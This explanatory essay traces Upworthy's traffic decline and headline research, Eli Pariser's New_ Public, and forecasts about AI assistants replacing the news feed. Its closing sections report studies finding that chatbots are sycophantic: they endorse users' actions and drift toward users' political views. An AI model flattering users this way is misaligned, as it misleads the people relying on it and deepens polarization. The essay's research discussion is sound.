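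The strongest testimony against Facebook comes from Stein, a former Upworthy employee, who says in *No, Facebook does not just "show people what they want"* that the change halved traffic overnight on December 19. The monthly totals are consistent with this. A halving on that date would cut December's audience by about a fifth and January's by half, and the actual falls from November were 22% and 44%. Similar sites also lost traffic. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* reported that between November and January, Upworthy lost 51% of its traffic and Elite Daily, another viral publisher, lost 47%.

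But HuffPost attributed the November peak to two enormous hits and argued that any later month would have looked weak by comparison. Koechley made the same argument in Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works*, adding that even January's audience was larger than October's. He also said Upworthy had chosen to publish fewer stories that were merely uplifting. The two articles disagree about whether Distractify, an Upworthy imitator, lost or gained visitors in December, so comparing the sites doesn't establish why Upworthy's audience fell.

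A temporary spike can't explain why the audience fell to 20 million by November 2014, below its level in July 2013. Facebook had made another change that August, this time aimed directly at clickbait, headlines that urge people to click but tell them little. In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang (2014) wrote that a link would rank lower if people came straight back to Facebook after clicking it, or if it got many clicks but few likes or comments. But Upworthy's traffic was already falling that spring. At the time, Pariser said the decline was both Upworthy's own fault and a choice, according to the Benton Institute. In 2017 he told NPR that Facebook had wanted to promote its own content. Since Upworthy depended on Facebook's goodwill in 2014, his earlier answer may have been partly diplomatic.

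Readers were also losing interest. Robertson and colleagues found that the later Upworthy published a headline, the fewer clicks it drew. This effect was about twenty times as large as that of negative wording on the same scale. The tests ran on Upworthy's own pages, where Facebook did not control which headlines people saw. Changes in the site's layout or audience may explain some of the decline, but imitators had also made the style familiar.

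Facebook therefore probably caused much of the sudden loss that winter, and its clickbait rules made recovery harder. But the evidence doesn't support blaming Facebook for the whole fall from 87 million, because that figure was a fluke and the headlines were losing their effect anyway.

### Did the headlines manipulate people?

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told NPR that Upworthy had perfected a way of "manipulating people through headlines" into seeing things they might not otherwise want to see. Facebook's research supported part of the complaint. In an initial survey, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

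Pariser defended the method when David Carr of the *New York Times* challenged him on stage in March 2014. According to Poynter (2014), he said Upworthy succeeded only when people liked its stories enough to share them. Stein argues similarly that readers stayed a long time, shared the stories and came back, which people who felt tricked would not do. But Facebook's engineers said people clicked on such stories without staying long or sharing much. One analysis that Mitchell cites found Upworthy's average post about 50% more likely to be shared than BuzzFeed's, so the engineers' claim about sharing fits Upworthy badly, though it may fit its imitators better.

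Sharing is decent evidence that people liked what they found, but it doesn't answer an objection that follows from Pariser's own book. The book credited newspaper headlines with showing readers what they skip. A curiosity gap headline hides its subject, so someone who skips it learns nothing. NPR's example, for a video about American health care, began "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind". Pariser first rated the headline three out of ten, then lowered his score to two.

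The company eventually conceded much of the point. Koechley apologized in March 2015, saying, "We sort of unleashed a monster." O'Leary's new rule was that writers who promised a story would make readers cry had to have cried over it themselves.

### What researchers learned from the tests

Robertson and colleagues used the archive to test whether negative words attract clicks. They used a small part of the data to settle their hypotheses and analysis before receiving the main sample of 22,743 tests. Removing tests that did not compare different headlines left 12,448, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity.

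For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word means about three extra clicks per 10,000 viewers. Words expressing sadness also raised clicks, while words expressing joy or fear lowered them. Anger had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected both anger and fear to attract readers.

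Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to readers, but its writers decided which headlines contained negative words. A headline with "awful" in it may differ in other ways from the one it was tested against, so the 2.3% cannot be attributed to the word alone. The sample also includes tests from the faulty period. The Upworthy Research Archive says its team checked with the researchers who wrote six peer-reviewed studies and found no results materially affected.

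The paper also reports that stories about government and the economy drew fewer clicks than those about entertainment or people, and that negative words increased clicks most for the first group. The topic labels are rough, since people matched headlines to them correctly only 51% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Still, the result suggests that it was harder to get people to click on civic stories, even at a site built to promote them, and that negative wording was one of the things that helped.

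More recent studies use the archive to see whether language models can replace human readers in headline testing. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) compares a model's estimate with the real difference in clicks across 417 tests in which one headline asked a question and the other didn't. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) tests whether models playing invented readers can rank headlines better than a model playing a generic reader. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) has models guess the winner of each pair of headlines, though its instructions wrongly state that the tests ran on Facebook. All three rely on clicks from 2013 to 2015, and the steady fall in Upworthy's click rates makes it doubtful that the same headlines would win today. *TEA-Time* (2026) uses the archive to study this problem of applying an effect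 measured at one time to another time.

### Pariser's verdict

Nieman Lab's *Could social media support healthy online conversations?* (2024) quotes an email in which Pariser described Upworthy as a "'work within the existing system' project". He was proud of much of its work but said that its impact had been constrained by "algorithmic choices that prioritized the company's engagement metrics" and by "the limits of what is possible in a VC backed business" (one funded by venture capital).

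The first explanation fits the history, because Upworthy could choose its stories but not Facebook's rules for distributing them. But it leaves out Upworthy's own role in choosing headlines by clicks, a measure Pariser had criticized in his book. The second explanation is plausible, but a nonprofit relying on Facebook for readers would have faced the same ranking changes. Pariser's next organization, New_ Public, is a nonprofit, and he called it "more of a 'we need some new systems' project".

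## What does Pariser do at New_ Public, and what does he expect from AI?

Pariser now co-directs New_ Public. The idea for it dates from the aftermath of the 2016 election, when filter bubbles were back in the news and most of the debate was about how to make Facebook a little better. Pariser found that debate frustrating. He told Nieman Lab that he wanted to start from the information and conversation a democracy needs, and then judge existing platforms against that.

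### From Civic Signals to New_ Public

In 2018 Pariser began a research project called Civic Signals with Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin, who was asking similar questions, though Nieman Lab dates their partnership to 2019. They wanted to identify what a healthy online space does for the people in it. They produced a list of 14 "signals", supported by a survey of more than 20,000 people in 20 countries. The signals come under four headings: welcoming people, connecting them, helping them understand and helping them act. Examples include keeping people safe, building bridges between groups, showing reliable information and supporting civic action.

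Engagement doesn't directly measure any of these, so the list gave designers other goals. But people may not choose what they say they value in a survey, like the Netflix customers in *The Filter Bubble*. Only a working product could show whether people would use a space built around the signals.

In 2021 the project became New_ Public. It was then a partnership between Stroud's research center and the National Conference on Citizenship, which was its fiscal sponsor. New America, a think tank where Pariser had a fellowship, had incubated the project. He has also held fellowships at the Roosevelt Institute, Harvard and Princeton.

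Deepti Doshi joined Pariser and Stroud as a co-director in spring 2022. She told Kramer in *Introducing our new Co-Director* that she was there to help a research organization start building products. She had organized neighborhoods in India after meeting Marshall Ganz, one of MoveOn's critics, at Harvard's Kennedy School. She then spent seven years at Facebook, where she led a team supporting the people who run its groups. She told Nieman Lab that those people asked for better tools, but the engineers had priorities more closely tied to growth and engagement.

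By July 2024 New_ Public had left its sponsor to become an independent nonprofit, and Stroud had moved to the board. Pariser was still co-director in July 2026, according to Semafor's *Eli Pariser on the end of the feed and how AI will* (2026).

New_ Public spent about $4 million in its 2023 fiscal year and was aiming for $5 million to $6 million in 2024, with 18 full-time employees. Its largest funders in 2023 were the Walmart Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the Jennifer and Jonathan Allan Soros Foundation, the Henry Luce Foundation and the Open Society Foundations. Doshi said the budget was high for a nonprofit of that size because it had to compete with technology companies for engineers and designers. Because it is funded by grants, New_ Public doesn't have the kind of investors who, in Pariser's view, limited Upworthy, but it depends on foundations, which can lose interest.

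### Why the internet needs parks

Pariser borrows his main argument from city planning. Towns have long had to get strangers to behave well together, and they do it partly with sidewalks, parks and libraries. He told The Markup that no town would leave all of that to whatever businesses were nearby, but that is what has happened online. In his essay *To Mend a Broken Internet, Create Online Parks*, he adds that the large platforms can't fill the gap because their owners designed them to make money from attention. New_ Public uses the term "digital public space" for an online place built for its community and answerable to it.

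He divides a physical public space into three parts and finds an online equivalent for each. The built environment corresponds to code. Programming, in the sense of a park's concerts and chess tables, corresponds to what people do in the online space. "Mayoralty", the work of someone who looks after the place, corresponds to human moderation. He thinks platforms put most of their effort into code and neglect the other two.

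This is why he doesn't expect regulation to be enough. In *‘Filter Bubble’ author Eli Pariser on why we need publicly owned social* (2019), an interview with The Verge, he called a bill on algorithm transparency "necessary but not sufficient". Such a law could help people learn how a feed ranks posts, but it would not give them an alternative.

His favorite example is Front Porch Forum, a discussion service with a forum for every town in Vermont. Pariser said about two-thirds of the state's households belonged. Staff read each post before it goes out and send back the ones that are too rude. Everything else goes to members in a single daily email, which reaches them unranked, like MoveOn's emails. Neighbors who want to argue must wait a day for each reply, and few people will keep a quarrel going for a week at that pace.

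Front Porch Forum is a business, which complicates the comparison with parks. It has no venture capital and isn't trying to grow fast, which Pariser says is why it can be slow. This suggests that what a company tries to maximize may matter more than whether the public owns it. Vermont is also small and has strong traditions of local government, so the same design might be less effective where neighbors have little to do with one another.

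### Stewards

New_ Public uses the word *steward* for someone who sets norms and moderates in an online community. Stewards, most of them volunteers, run the Facebook groups, email lists and Discord servers where people ask about road closures and babysitters. In towns without a newspaper, these groups may be the main source of local news. A Pew survey cited by Nieman Lab found that 52% of American adults at least sometimes got local news from such groups in 2024, up from 38% in 2018.

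Pariser is interested in these groups partly because they are small. He doesn't think anyone can moderate conversation well among billions of people. Doshi similarly says of Twitter that a "global town square" is a contradiction, because a town square only works at a certain size.

In June 2024 they announced a Local Lab to learn from stewards, starting with eight in two pilots. One pilot had stewards build relationships with each other, and the other tested a weekly digest of a group's posts. Each steward in the accompanying eight-week fellowship got $1,000. Doshi called the stipend a minimum, because group administrators had told her team at Facebook that they spent 20 to 60 hours a week on the work. She wants a lasting way to pay stewards.

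Pariser advises stewards to agree on rules at the start. He says groups often blow up when a moderator removes someone under a rule nobody had written down, and that person then campaigns against the group. Many stewards ban national politics for this reason. He knows of towns that ended up with one group for Biden supporters and another for Trump supporters, which he said "breaks my heart".

### The broadcasters' incubator and Roundabout

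New_ Public works on two kinds of product. The first comes from the Public Spaces Incubator, a partnership with public broadcasters that designs and tests prototypes of better places for online conversation. In 2024 the broadcasters came from Canada, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland. Doshi likes public broadcasters as partners because they already reach large audiences, as Facebook does, but their directors see themselves as guardians of democracy and don't answer to advertisers.

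Roundabout, New_ Public's own app for local communities, was about to enter closed testing in November 2025, when Stroud presented a national poll on local online groups at an event. According to the event handout, New_ Public's *The Local Connection Crisis* (2025), people value these groups but want more from them than they get. They leave when a group is toxic or makes them feel unwelcome or overwhelmed. Stroud said results were similar in cities, suburbs and more rural areas. Pariser saw "some signs that stewardship helps" and said stewards on Facebook must constantly fight the algorithm over which posts to highlight.

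Roundabout's five pilots have reported over 5,000 new accounts in six months, or about 1,000 each. That is a respectable start, since many local apps never attract enough neighbors to be useful. But the figure doesn't show how many people came back, whether they talked to anyone new, or whether a Facebook group would have worked just as well. The membership totals of MoveOn and Avaaz had the same weakness. To succeed by the standards of Civic Signals, the pilots would have to show stronger local ties or more trust between groups.

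### *After the Feed*

In autumn 2025 New_ Public published a policy on its own use of AI, which its head of editorial introduced in a newsletter (Kramer, in *New_ Public’s AI framework*). The staff were using AI to get more done with a small team. Designers who couldn't write much code, for instance, were building working prototypes with it. The staff also hoped it would spare moderators tedious work and turn long, messy threads into guides that a community could reuse. The policy also lists harms, including lost jobs and badly paid data labeling, and commits the staff to being open about their experiments and keeping "humans in the driver's seat". That principle is too general to settle harder questions, such as whether software may reject a post without a person seeing it.

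In the same newsletter, Pariser asked readers to send in "signals", by which he now meant small, surprising things they had noticed online. He was collecting them for a report on how AI was changing the way people connect. *After the Feed* came out in May 2026. In *wtf is an agentic interface*, Alderson (2026) describes it as an 80-page deck by Pariser and his team, and the software company tchop names Pariser as lead author.

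The report's central prediction is that *agentic interfaces* will replace the feed as the main place people get information. An agentic interface is an AI chat or assistant that gathers and summarizes information for one user. *AI may be the new gatekeepers, but human connection is more needed* quotes the team calling these tools "the new intermediaries for information about the world around you". A feed ranks other people's posts but still shows them to the user. An assistant reads them and writes something new, so publishers will increasingly be writing for software. It may also draw on the user's inbox, calendar and documents, as Public Media Innovators' *When AI Mediates the World* points out, whereas the feed relied mainly on what people did online.

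The team also expects trust to become scarce. AI makes it easy to harass people on a large scale and to fake likes, followers and reviews, so the usual signs of popularity become unreliable. The report proposes replacing them with "thick reputation", such as a record of two years' thoughtful contributions to a community, or a recommendation from people one already trusts. This would be harder to fake than 10,000 followers, though someone could presumably use a bot to build up a two-year record.

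According to Johnson in *We Don't Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One*, a platform for a community of 500 people used to cost millions of dollars to build and now costs a few hundred dollars a month. In the report's hopeful scenario, a book club or a neighborhood could have software made for it, and open protocols would let members take their history with them when they moved to another space. AI would stay in the background as a kind of shared memory.

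Cheap software removes only one obstacle. Facebook groups are already free to set up, and neighbors use them largely because other neighbors are there. Cheaper code also doesn't lower the cost of stewards' time. If thousands of new spaces open, they will need thousands more people willing to look after them.

### Can AI take over the easy work?

Doshi suggested in 2024 that AI could do some of a steward's routine work. It could check whether applicants live in the town, approve or block comments when the decision is clear, and leave the doubtful ones to a person.

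Angelica Quicksey, New_ Public's managing director, raised a problem with this in her 2026 conversation with Johnson. She pointed to research on call centers, where staff burned out faster after companies moved the easy requests to self-service and left them with only the hard ones. Johnson said this was because the easy calls had given them a rest, and that routine work may also be how stewards get to know their communities.

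The comparison is worrying but not exact. When software handles the easy calls in a call center, workers get more hard calls, but a volunteer steward could use the time for something pleasant or stop for the day. Pariser said in 2024 that friendly prompts, such as asking members to praise a helpful neighbor, work well but take time that stewards now spend on trolls and spam. Automation would help if it gave stewards that time back, but it could wear them out if a group used it to grow until hard cases filled their day. New_ Public could test this by comparing how long stewards stay with and without the tools.

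### The filter bubble of one

Quicksey's larger worry is what she calls the "filter bubble of one", in which each person's information is so closely fitted to them that they share none of it with anyone else. She thinks this is likely if nobody designs against it. In *Rewiring Democracy*, a 2025 book that New_ Public excerpted, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe how it could happen. In *Will AI break democracy or fix it?*, they explain that a feed could only choose among existing stories, but AI can write a new one in the tone a reader prefers, ask whether the reader found it biased or boring, and adjust. They expect politicians to respond with narrow promises aimed at each person's interests, because a speech on general policy would reach few people's personalized news.

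Johnson says the old filter bubble at least had other people in it, but when Pariser defined the term in 2011, he wrote that each person was alone in the bubble. The newer part of the worry is that AI can tailor the text itself, so two people using different assistants may never see the same sentence, whereas different feeds might still show them the same article.

### How many people get news from chatbots?

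So far, few people get their news from AI. Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and 24% used them every day. According to Public Media Innovators, 42% used AI to search for information, but only 13% used it to get news.

The forecast is about where things are heading, so 13% doesn't refute it. The figure does suggest that New_ Public was early in announcing a new era. The survey may undercount people who get news from AI, because Google now puts AI summaries in ordinary search results and some readers may not count those. On the other hand, asking a chatbot about a story is a smaller change than letting an assistant choose the day's news.

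Pariser's prediction depends on that second habit. Semafor's hosts asked him in July 2026 how soon AI would change people's morning routines, and whether centralizing everyone's attention had been a mistake. The media newsletter The Rebooting agrees with his forecast and calls personal news briefings from AI agents "inevitable", but its example is OpenAI's Pulse, a feature it also describes as "short-lived".

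### Do chatbots pull people apart or together?

If chatbots gave everyone much the same answers, a filter bubble of one would be less likely. Eric Levitz made a case for this in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), drawing on the philosopher Dan Williams and the journalist Dylan Matthews. They think chatbots move people towards a common picture of reality that gives experts more influence, as network television once did.

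Levitz cites a study of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests that X users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. The two chatbots usually agreed and rarely disagreed strongly. When researchers used Grok through its developer interface, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In a 2024 experiment, people who believed conspiracy theories made lasting changes to their beliefs after debating them with a chatbot. Levitz also sees a commercial reason for accuracy, because law firms won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong, and it is hard to make a model unreliable only about politics. He adds that people can admit a mistake to a chatbot in private without losing face.

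Pariser acknowledges that chatbots tend to drift towards a user's views in long conversations, and that they take income from the news organizations whose reporting they summarize. He adds that a consensus could be wrong, and would be harder to correct if every chatbot repeated it.

William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarization at Northwestern University, answered this line of argument in June 2026, though in reply to a similar *Financial Times* article rather than to Levitz. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, they object that the encouraging experiments used chatbots that researchers had set up to challenge people with evidence. Commercial chatbots tend towards *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. Advertising could make this worse. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and within six weeks was earning from them at a rate of over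 $100 million a year. OpenAI says ads don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel see a less direct danger, that a company that earns more when people stay longer will gradually design its product to keep them there, as Facebook did.

There is good evidence that chatbots are sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That study was about personal conduct, not news. *AI Pandering* (2026), which is closer to Pariser's subject, tested ChatGPT and Grok in conversations with AI-driven stand-ins for users with different political views. The chatbots moved towards the stand-in's starting position in 60% to 90% of conversations. Real users may behave differently, and a chatbot can move towards someone's view without ending up close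 to it.

These findings are compatible with Levitz's. People who ask a chatbot to check a single claim will probably all get roughly the same answer. That may not be true for people who talk politics for months with an assistant that remembers them, the kind of use *After the Feed* predicts. Brady and Finkel therefore have the better argument about the future Pariser describes, while Levitz has the better evidence about how people have used chatbots so far.

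Even if Levitz is right, part of Pariser's concern would remain. Since 2021 he has cared more about relationships than about content, and neighbors can get the same accurate summary from their AI assistants without speaking to each other.
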